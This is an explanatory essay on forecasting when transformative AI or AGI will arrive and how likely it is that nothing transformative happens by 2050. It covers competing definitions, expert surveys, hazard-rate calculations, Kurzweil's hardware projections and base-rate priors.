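# Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, and the chance that nothing transformative happens by 2050

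## What is being forecast and how a forecast is expressed

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasts of its arrival run from the late 2020s to after 2100. They come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of experienced forecasters, online prediction platforms, and models of computing power and economic growth. Governments, companies and charities use them to decide how soon to prepare. People were making forecasts about AI long before today's systems existed. In a 1972 poll, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at adult human level (Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

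Forecasters give different dates partly because they disagree about the world and partly because they are forecasting different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement to definitions. They think a lot would remain even if everyone used the same definitions, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Readers need to know which event each forecaster has in mind to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart.

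### The events

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave it two definitions. The first is AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the one that farming or industry brought about. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which any one of these would satisfy:

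- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that ends up with the main credit for such a transition.
- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI that is itself the main driver of such a transition.

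The short definition describes an effect on the world, while the detailed one mostly describes what a system can do. An AI that could do most 2016 jobs for about what it costs to employ people would meet the detailed definition as soon as it worked, even if no employer had bought it yet. Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he expects that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one too.

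It is easy to underestimate how large a change has to be to count as transformative. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who met the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar and usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift after the industrial revolution was far larger than the shifts around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. By that standard, AI could become a very important technology and still not be transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several published definitions, says it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. Muehlhauser's chart doesn't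 settle that for borderline cases.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, but each forecaster sets the bar separately. Sarma and colleagues use "most economically valuable work at or above human level". Among the alternatives they list is a much higher bar, matching the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a psychological one, matching a well-educated adult across ten areas such as reasoning and memory. (On that last measure GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.)

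The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. It has the most exact definition of AGI, which is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

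Some experts would already count a forecast of "AGI by 2030" as correct if it didn't define AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang both said that AGI was here. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which adds that no generally accepted empirical test exists. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser found researchers who disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it came with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, who helped to found the field, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need the whole internet to learn.

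High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is an even more confusing term, because surveys have used it for two different events. Müller and Bostrom coined it for a survey in 2012 and 2013, to avoid words like "singularity" that respondents might associate with a particular camp. They meant a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and they later admitted that they should have said what "most" covers. It could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions most people work in. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the third in a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, uses the same term for something much harder to achieve, unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates from the two surveys therefore can't be read as a trend.

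The AI Impacts surveys ask about full automation of labour as well as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Full automation is reached when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and both exclude jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The two events have nearly the same definition, but the median date in the 2023 survey was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

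Sarma and colleagues write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The wording of the question contradicts this, though Grace and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have read it that way. The RAND review also pairs the later survey's dates with Müller and Bostrom's easier definition of HLMI. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft and human researchers checked it, so it is a good guide to the definitions, but what respondents saw has to be checked against the original questions.

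Karnofsky's later essay *AI Timelines* defines explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the pace of recent decades. At 3% a year, output doubles in roughly 23 years and is a third larger after ten years. At 30%, it doubles in under three years and is almost fourteen times as large after ten.

"Singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can mean the date at which a growth formula reaches infinity. If the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity, because every doubling takes the same amount of time. Nothing physical grows to infinity, so forecasters use the word loosely to mean change so fast that past trends no longer help predict what comes next. They usually have in mind what Müller and Bostrom describe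 as an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine of roughly human ability builds a more able one, which then builds one more able still.

### From capability to a changed society

These terms differ in how capable a machine must be and how far its effects must have spread. Sarma and colleagues divide the path into stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people use it in widely available products and ordinary workflows. After that, it begins to have large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

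| Event | What has to be true on the date | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | Capability |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A system on the market beats the 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work | Capability, and a product for sale |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Capability |
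| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply | Capability |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky's short definition) | AI has set off a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution | Changed society |
| Explosive growth | World output grows by more than 30% a year | Changed society, visible in output statistics |
| Singularity | Change outruns any forecast from past trends | Changed society |

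The table lists milestones roughly from least to most demanding, but they could be reached in a different order. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be mostly less restrictive than AGI or HLMI. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did while lacking many ordinary human abilities. It would count as transformative because the term requires large effects on the world but not the full range of human abilities. Explosive growth is a stricter requirement, since a transformation that came through surveillance or weapons might never produce 30% growth.

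The time between an AI capability and its economic effect is a separate forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, but they warn that software can spread much faster. They also note that computer scientists tend to forecast the capability and economists the economic effect, so a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right.

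Even a forecast with "transformative" in its title can be about the first stage. Open Philanthropy gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, but Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that the impact only had to be more or less settled by then, even if it had not yet been felt.

### Probability spread over years

A forecast should spread probability over many years, because nobody can responsibly name the single year in which any of this will happen. Forecasters usually show this as a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each year. Grace and colleagues built their curve from three points per survey respondent. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a year for each, and the other half received three future dates and gave a probability for each. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each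 person's points and averaged the curves.

The median date, when the curve crosses 50%, is the figure people quote most often, but it doesn't show how the probability is spread over time. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reports that the HLMI curve reaches 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. It takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50%, then 63 years to reach 80%. He recommends giving at least two points on the curve rather than the median alone, which seems right for a curve this lopsided.

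The lopsidedness is also why people use medians instead of means. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent put the 50% date at 2040, while the mean was 2081, because an answer can't be earlier than the present but could be as late as the year 5000. A cumulative curve can also level off below 100%, because the event may never happen. When asked for the year of 90% probability, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never", and the published averages leave them out.

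The survival probability is the chance that the event has not happened by a given date, or one minus the cumulative probability. The chance that nothing transformative happens by 2050 is the survival probability for that year.

The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a particular year if it has not happened before. Survival over several years is the product of each year's chance of getting through without the event. If the hazard is a constant *h*, survival after *n* years is

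(1 − *h*)^*n*

Take a hazard of 3% a year, starting at the end of 2026 and running to the end of 2050. That is 24 years, and 0.97^24 is about 0.48. So there is a 48% chance that the event has not happened by 2050 and a 52% chance that it has. It's tempting to add the years up instead, which gives 24 × 3% = 72%, but that counts the risk of later years even in cases where the event has already happened. Small differences in the yearly hazard add up to very different outlooks for mid-century:

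| Constant hazard from 2027 | Chance of no event by the end of 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 79% | 2095 |
| 2% a year | 62% | 2061 |
| 3% a year | 48% | 2049 |
| 5% a year | 29% | 2040 |
| 10% a year | 8% | 2033 |

Real forecasts rarely have a constant hazard. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If we treat the first figure as exactly 10%, the implied hazard averages about 0.7% a year up to 2036, 2.4% a year from then to 2060, and 1% a year for the rest of the century. Most of the chance of arrival this century therefore falls between 2036 and 2060. The drop after 2060 makes sense if failure to build transformative AI by then would suggest that the problem is harder than it looked.

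Hazards also show how to update a forecast when transformative AI doesn't arrive. Karnofsky's 2021 view gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. If 2036 passes without it, someone who held that view and learned nothing else should lower their forecast for 2060 to 44%, because 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points fall between 2036 and 2060.

Some published medians assume that AGI arrives by a certain date, which makes them earlier than the unconditional medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%, which leaves a 60% chance that it has not arrived. The unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because they combine medians taken across many people, but they are more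 accurate than reading the 2050 median as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050.

The question also had an unusual target, which was whether more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. That could happen before or after AGI arrives. According to a reader's comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the institute corrected a related result. It had reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but later reworded this to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panellists to say that progress had been rapid.

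### Three outcomes that people call "no change"

Two forecasters with the same beliefs can look like an optimist and a sceptic if one forecasts AGI and the other forecasts the transformation that follows it. Suppose both put the hazard of AGI at 3% a year and think AGI will take exactly 20 years, the low end of the electrification estimates, to show up in growth and daily life. The first forecaster's median date for AGI is 2049, and she gives a 52% chance that it arrives by 2050. The second forecaster's median date for the transformation is 2069, and he gives an 11% chance that it happens by 2050, because that would require AGI by 2030 and the chance of getting through the four years to 2030 without AGI is 0.97^4, or 89%.

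Their shared view gives a 48% chance that AGI has not arrived by 2050, and a further 40% chance that AGI exists but growth and daily life still follow past trends. People describe both cases as "no change", but they are very different worlds, because in the second AGI already exists and its effects may be on their way. "Status quo persists" means no AI-driven transformation by the stated date, for whatever reason, so it covers both cases and has a probability of 89% in this example. The numbers are only illustrative, and a shorter lag between AGI and its effects would quickly reduce the probability of the second case.

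"No change" can also have a stricter meaning, that nothing has broken the trend, whether AI, a war, a pandemic or some other catastrophe. If the two forecasters add an independent 0.2% yearly chance of a catastrophe large enough to break the trend, the chance of getting through 24 years without one is about 95%, and the chance of an unbroken trend falls from 89% to 84%. If "status quo persists" means only that AI has not transformed anything, a nuclear war in 2035 that ended AI research would count towards it, even though the war would have changed life drastically.

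Many surveys assume that no catastrophe interrupts research, but give that assumption little emphasis. Müller and Bostrom, and later Grace and colleagues, told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption" when they dated HLMI. A 50% chance by 2047 therefore assumes that research continues. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a disaster stops it first would lower the overall figure to about 47%. Grace and colleagues did not include this assumption in their question on full automation of labour, and they give that as one possible reason for its later dates.

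## Choosing the target date: why the middle of the century

A date such as 2050 can be a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, or a target date for asking how likely it is to arrive by then. People can choose a target date simply because it is useful to them, whereas they need evidence about AI to make a forecast. The middle of the century has been used in both ways, and it's easy to mistake its popularity as a target date for evidence that transformative AI will arrive around then.

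There are five usual reasons for choosing it:

- Projections of computing power reach estimates of the brain's capacity around then.
- Surveys of experts clustered there.
- Survey designers like to ask about round years.
- The date falls within the lives of people who are making plans now.
- It is far enough away for fast and slow forecasts to give clearly different answers.

Of the reasons for choosing mid-century, only computing power and the surveys are evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, and both are weaker evidence for a mid-century arrival than they seem. The others are reasons to ask about 2050 regardless of the answer.

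### Dates from computing power

The earliest dated forecasts were for well before the middle of this century. The online list *Timeline of AI timelines* starts with Alan Turing, who in 1950 expected that by 2000 people would be unable to tell a computer's answers to questions from a human's. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

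In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. By "ultraintelligent" he meant a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He expected it to set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that people would build one within the twentieth century, which puts his median date before 2001.

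Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's prediction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and then made his own. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year forecast for three decades, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is still about four years away.

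Vinge reasoned mostly from the steady improvement of hardware. He described a 1992 workshop where participants argued about how far computers were from the raw power of a human brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, and that computers might therefore fall short by a factor of ten billion.

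If computing power doubles every 18 months, it takes 15 years to close a thousandfold gap and 50 years to close a ten-billionfold gap. The same trend would therefore close the gap in 2007 or 2042, depending on how much computation a neuron does. Vinge thought that if the gap was the larger one, hardware progress might level off before closing it, and the Singularity might never come.

The best-known mid-century date comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In 2005 Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, set the Singularity at 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his calculation, which goes roughly like this:

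1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10^12 a year on computing, up from $10^11 in 2005. That is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new computers will add 10^26 calculations per second.
3. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10^16 calculations per second. Ten billion brains, his round figure for humanity, make 10^26, so a year's new computers will match all living human brains.
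4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second. A year's new computers will then add 10^35, a billion times the human total.

Computers catch up with human brains at step 3, in the early 2030s. Kurzweil doesn't count that as the Singularity because he thinks the expansion of intelligence is not yet profound enough. He expected a single brain's worth of hardware to cost $1,000 in 2020, and a machine to pass the Turing test, by conversing indistinguishably from a human, by 2029. So 2045 comes from his choice of a billion as the threshold. AI Impacts finds it unclear why events in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive, and suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound.

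The last step also needs hardware to improve much faster than it was improving when Kurzweil wrote. Between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, the computing that $1,000 buys has to rise a billionfold. That takes 30 doublings in at most 15 years, or one every six months. In 2005, Kurzweil put the pace at about one doubling a year, which would take 30 years and move the date to the early 2060s. (Starting from his 2020 figure instead gives about 2053.) Kurzweil has kept the date. The publisher's description of his later book still gives 2045, now as the year by which people can connect their brains to AI and become a million times more intelligent.

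Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough without software. He argued that the understanding of the brain needed for the software was also growing exponentially, because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. AI Impacts points out that he never converts this growth into years or compares it with the hardware trend, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

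Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, make a more general objection to dates of this kind. They distinguish "grind", meaning progress that comes from enough work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well, but insight is harder to predict. Hardly any mathematician tries to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though mathematicians know what they are trying to prove. Someone who forecasts that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed is treating it as pure grind. That might be right, but the forecaster has to show that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many don't.

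The hardware argument for mid-century is weaker than its reputation suggests. In most of the projections that Vinge and Kurzweil reported, computers matched the computing power of one brain between about 2000 and the early 2030s. A later date required an extra assumption, such as a much more powerful neuron or a threshold far above human level. Some later, more careful hardware estimates did fall near mid-century, including Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which used the cost of training a brain-sized model and gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2055.

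### Dates from surveys

Surveys are the other main source of mid-century forecasts. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) collects those from 1972 onwards. Between 2009 and 2013, six groups of respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI:

| Group | Respondents | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
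| Conference on the impacts of AGI, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference, 2012 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Leading AI researchers, 2013 | 29 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Greek AI association, 2013 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |

All six medians for a 50% chance fall between 2040 and 2050, but they come from only three separate studies, with 226 respondents in total, because the last four rows are the four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The respondents also did not all forecast the same event. Those in the 2009 study estimated when a machine would pass the Turing test, while Müller and Bostrom's estimated when one would be able to do most human professions.

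The respondents were also an unusual group, many of them from AGI conferences. AI Impacts expects such people to predict early dates, partly because optimists are more likely to enter the field and partly because people underestimate how long their own projects will take, but they also have the most relevant expertise. The leading AI researchers, who mostly did not work on AGI, gave the same median of 2040 as the AGI conference participants, so enthusiasm for AGI can't fully explain the early dates. However, only 29% of the leading researchers approached replied, and only 10% of those in the Greek association.

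Other polls from before 2016 are more scattered. Kruel interviewed 37 people, many of them AGI researchers, and got a median of 2035. Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to reports on emerging technologies, few of whom worked on AI, and got a median of 2085 for a machine equivalent to the human brain. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, the median estimate was more than 50 years away.

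The economist Robin Hanson instead asked around ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. At that rate, most fields would need more than 200 years to reach human ability. The survey was tiny and informal, but the experts were describing progress they had seen themselves.

Individual predictions also centred on mid-century. AI Impacts (2015) found a median of 2042 among public predictions made outside surveys, though AGI researchers and futurists had medians in the early 2030s. This clustering came from a few small studies of overlapping communities, and it did not last. The large AI Impacts survey of 2016 produced medians from 2056 to beyond 2106, depending on the question.

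These people were also very unsure when AI would arrive. Their dates for a 10% chance of AI fall in the 2020s and their dates for a 90% chance range from 2065 to 2150, so they thought it could come in almost any decade of this century.

### Round years and fixed answers

Five of the six medians in the table end in a zero, probably because respondents rounded. Rounding by a few years matters little in a forecast this uncertain, but it makes the agreement look closer than it was, since someone who vaguely thinks "about thirty or forty years" will write down 2040 or 2050.

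The form of the question matters more. In Michie's 1972 poll, the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Respondents chose from a list where the neighbouring options were 20 years and more than 50. Nearly a third picked 50 years, which shows that they found 20 too soon and "more than 50" too late, but not that they favoured 2022 in particular.

Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has the same problem. He asked when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 of 193 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists this as a prediction of ">2041", but 2041 is just the year when the "more than 25 years" bracket began. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2400.

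Other surveys fix the years and ask for probabilities. If a designer asks about 2030, 2050 and 2100, the results will include a figure for 2050 even if no respondent thinks the year is special. Journalists and later researchers then quote the figure, and the next designer asks about 2050 again so the results can be compared. The format can also shift the answers. AI Impacts reports that people tend to give earlier dates when they name a year for a fixed probability than when they give a probability for a fixed year.

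Karnofsky's 2021 forecast, for example, uses target dates chosen for convenience. He gave probabilities for 2036, 2060 and 2100, which *Forecasting transformative AI* explains as "within 15 years", "within 40 years" (rounded from 2061) and "this century". Open Philanthropy had also already been forecasting for 2036 since 2016, when it was twenty years away. Someone using the same method in 2026 would pick 2041, 2066 and 2100.

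One of his dates, 2060, is also his median forecast. He gave no figure for 2050, but his figures imply a hazard of about 2.4% a year between 2036 and 2060, which puts his probability by 2050 at about 36%. If he had been asked about 2050 instead, people might now quote his forecast as "probably not by mid-century", even though his beliefs would have been the same.

### Within a lifetime

Someone who is 35 today will be 59 in 2050. Pensions, mortgages and power stations involve commitments of about that length, so it makes sense to ask what the world may be like by then. But expecting to be alive in 2050 may also bias people's forecasts. They might predict that transformative AI will arrive within their lifetimes because they would like to see it or hope it will save them from dying.

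In 2007 Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, gave the name "Maes-Garreau law" to the idea that experts predict AI will arrive towards the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on a database of 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 onwards, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. For 55 of these, they could estimate when the predictor was likely to die. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death.

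They conclude that the law is false. They don't work out how many predictions would fall in that ten-year window by chance, but a real pattern should have put a good deal more than a fifth of them there. But this tests only the narrow version of the idea. A 30-year-old who predicted that AI would arrive when they were 50 would not count as evidence for the law, even if they were motivated by the wish to live to see it.

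A rival explanation fit the predictions somewhat better. People always predict AI in 15 to 25 years, on this account, because that is soon enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Of the 95 dated predictions, 34 (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence, which seems fair. Any set of predictions will be denser in some periods than others, and nearly two thirds of these fell outside the range. Armstrong also had to reduce each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint when a predictor gave a range of years, and phrases like "within thirty years" took some judgement. The best-supported finding is that the predictors agreed very little. Experts often differed by fifty years, and seven of the predictions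 were for after 2100.

This disagreement is roughly what Armstrong and Sotala expected. Experts do well at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on, such as short-range weather forecasting. Someone who forecasts human-level AI may never get any feedback.

Past forecasts are also evidence against the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Karnofsky cites a review of them that found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial software. Michie's respondents in 1972 were already looking 50 years ahead.

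The habit of predicting AI about twenty years ahead also can't explain the mid-century dates in the surveys. The six medians were between 27 and 39 years away when the respondents gave them, and Kurzweil's 2045 was 40 years away. Predictors with the habit would have said around 2030. But the habit could explain a new forecast of "around 2050", because 16 to 25 years from 2026 is 2042 to 2051.

### Telling fast forecasts from slow ones

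A target date is most informative when people who disagree would give very different probabilities that transformative AI will arrive by then. If the date is too near, nearly everyone says transformative AI probably won't arrive in time, and if it is too far away, most people say it probably will, apart from those who doubt that it will ever arrive.

Constant hazards from the end of 2026 show how this works:

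| Hazard | Chance by end of 2031 | Chance by end of 2050 | Chance by end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 5% | 21% | 52% |
| 10% a year | 41% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 30% a year | 83% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The gap between the 1% and 10% forecasters is 36 percentage points in 2031, 71 in 2050 and 47 in 2100, and it is widest in 2051. So 2050 is close to the best target date for an argument between someone who thinks transformative AI is about seven years off and someone who thinks it is about seventy years off.

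2050 is a poor choice of target date for an argument between two forecasters who both expect transformative AI soon. The 10% and 30% forecasters have median dates of 2033 and 2028, a difference that would matter a great deal to a government deciding what to do this year. Yet their figures for 2050 differ by only 8 percentage points, compared with 42 for 2031.

Differences between slower forecasts are easier to see at later target dates. Karnofsky compared several methods at three dates. He read the expert survey as giving about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. An estimate based on little more than how long people had been trying to build AGI, and how much effort they had put in, gave 8%, 13% and 20%. The two are only 12 points apart in 2036, close enough that someone could easily hold both views, but the gap grows to about 37 points in 2060 and 50 in 2100.

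### What 2050 measures now

When the AGI conference-goers gave a median forecast of 2040 in 2009, the year 2050 was 41 years away. It is now 24 years away, and forecasts have spread out on either side of it. By May 2023, AI Impacts was already reporting medians in the 2030s from prediction markets and platforms, and in the 2050s from the latest surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 experts still put AGI near mid-century, with roughly a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050.

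For forecasters like these, who expect transformative AI to arrive late, 2050 is near the centre of the distribution of arrival dates, and the probability they give for arrival by then depends heavily on how fast they expect progress to be.

For forecasters who expect transformative AI soon, 2050 is late in the range of likely dates, and the chance they give to no arrival by then depends less on the pace they expect than on how much they trust their own reasoning. Suppose a forecaster is certain that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived. Her median date is 2033, and she gives an 8% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2050. If she allows a one-in-five chance that she has misunderstood the problem and the true yearly chance is 1%, her median moves only to 2035, but the chance of no arrival by the end of 2050 rises to 22%. About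 16 of those 22 percentage points come from the possibility that she is wrong.

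## Starting from history: base rates and long-run growth

A forecaster can make a first estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2050 without knowing how AI systems work. One way is to count the years in which researchers have tried and failed to build AGI, and use that record to estimate the chance that they succeed in the next 24. This gives about a 2% to 25% chance of AGI by 2050, depending on how hard the problem looked at the outset. Another way is to extrapolate the growth of population and the world economy, which sped up for much of history. Simply extending this trend gives slightly better than even odds of explosive growth by 2050. But growth stopped speeding up around 1960, so the forecast depends heavily on what could make it speed up again.

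### Seventy years without AGI

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the end of 2026 they will have worked on it for 70 years without producing AGI, if AGI means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. (Brockman and Huang, who say that AGI is already here, would stop the count sooner.)

Suppose that each year of research has the same chance *p* of success, and that nobody knows what *p* is. For a known *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Since we don't know *p*, we have to average this over all its possible values, giving more weight to those that seemed plausible in 1956. A convenient set of weights is *b*(1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1), where a larger *b* favours smaller values of *p*. The average chance of *n* failures in a row then comes to

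*b* / (*b* + *n*)

After one year this is *b*/(*b* + 1), so the assumed chance of success in the first year, *f*, is 1/(*b* + 1). Turned round, *b* = 1/*f* − 1. To get the chance of failing for another *k* years after *n* failures, divide the chance of *n* + *k* failures by the chance of *n*:

(*b* + *n*) / (*b* + *n* + *k*)

In effect, *b* adds imaginary years of failure to the real ones. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would be very hard would start with many imaginary years.

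The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the case *b* = 1, where every value of *p* is equally plausible. He wanted to know how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. For AGI, *n* is 70 and *k* is 24, so the chance of no AGI by the end of 2050 is 71/95, or 75%. That leaves 25% for AGI. Other values of *f* give much lower figures:

| Assumed chance in the first year (*f*) | Chance in 2027 | Chance of AGI by 2050 | Median date |
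|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 25% | 2097 |
| 1/50 | 0.8% | 17% | 2145 |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 12% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 6% | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 2% | 3095 |

Laplace's rule is a poor fit for this problem. It implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If each lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success within ten years falls to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%. The 25% figure for 2050 still partly reflects the rule's high starting estimate, because 70 years of failure have not fully offset it.

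### Choosing a better starting point

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps the formula but bases *f* on the record of comparable projects. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. His estimate is what that person should believe before looking at any AI system.

He used four comparisons to choose *f*:

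- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but he had picked successes. Allowing for that, he gets about 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading.
- Technologies that scientific fields are trying to build now. If *f* were much above 1/100 for all of them, the world should expect far more transformative inventions per decade than seems believable.
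- Inventions that transformed work and society. He counts two so far and assumes that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives an upper limit of about 1/130.
- Famous mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians solve an open one with a probability of about 1/170 a year.

Davidson thinks all four arguments are fairly weak, especially the one from mathematics. He settles on a range for *f* of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. An *f* of 1/300 means a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years of work and a 50% chance in the first 299.

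If the yearly chance of AGI starts as low as 1/300, seventy years of failure reduce it only to 1/370, whereas under Laplace's rule they reduce it from 1/2 to about 1/72. A sceptic who gives AGI a 1% chance in the next few decades must therefore have expected it to take many centuries even before research began in 1956, because the failures since then can't justify so low an estimate.

Davidson also tests starting the count in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 falls from 4% to 0.2%. But a year in ancient Sumer contained far less technological progress than a year in the twentieth century. When he weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counts as only about 140 to 220 modern years, and the chance rises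 to about 3%.

AI research has grown enormously since 1956, so Davidson also tried counting the amount of research done instead of years. He assumed that every 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done has the same chance of producing AGI. He used a percentage increase rather than a fixed number of researcher-years because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI needs, and because each new idea may be harder to find than the last. If AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, like American research as a whole, the chance of AGI by 2036 would still be 4%. He puts its growth at about 11% a year, which raises the chance to 8%.

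He also tried counting increases in training compute, the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. This gives a 15% chance by 2036. Some of the rise comes from falling chip prices and growing budgets. The rest comes from giving half the weight to versions that ignore failures from the decades when computers were far less powerful than a brain, on the view that those failures are weak evidence.

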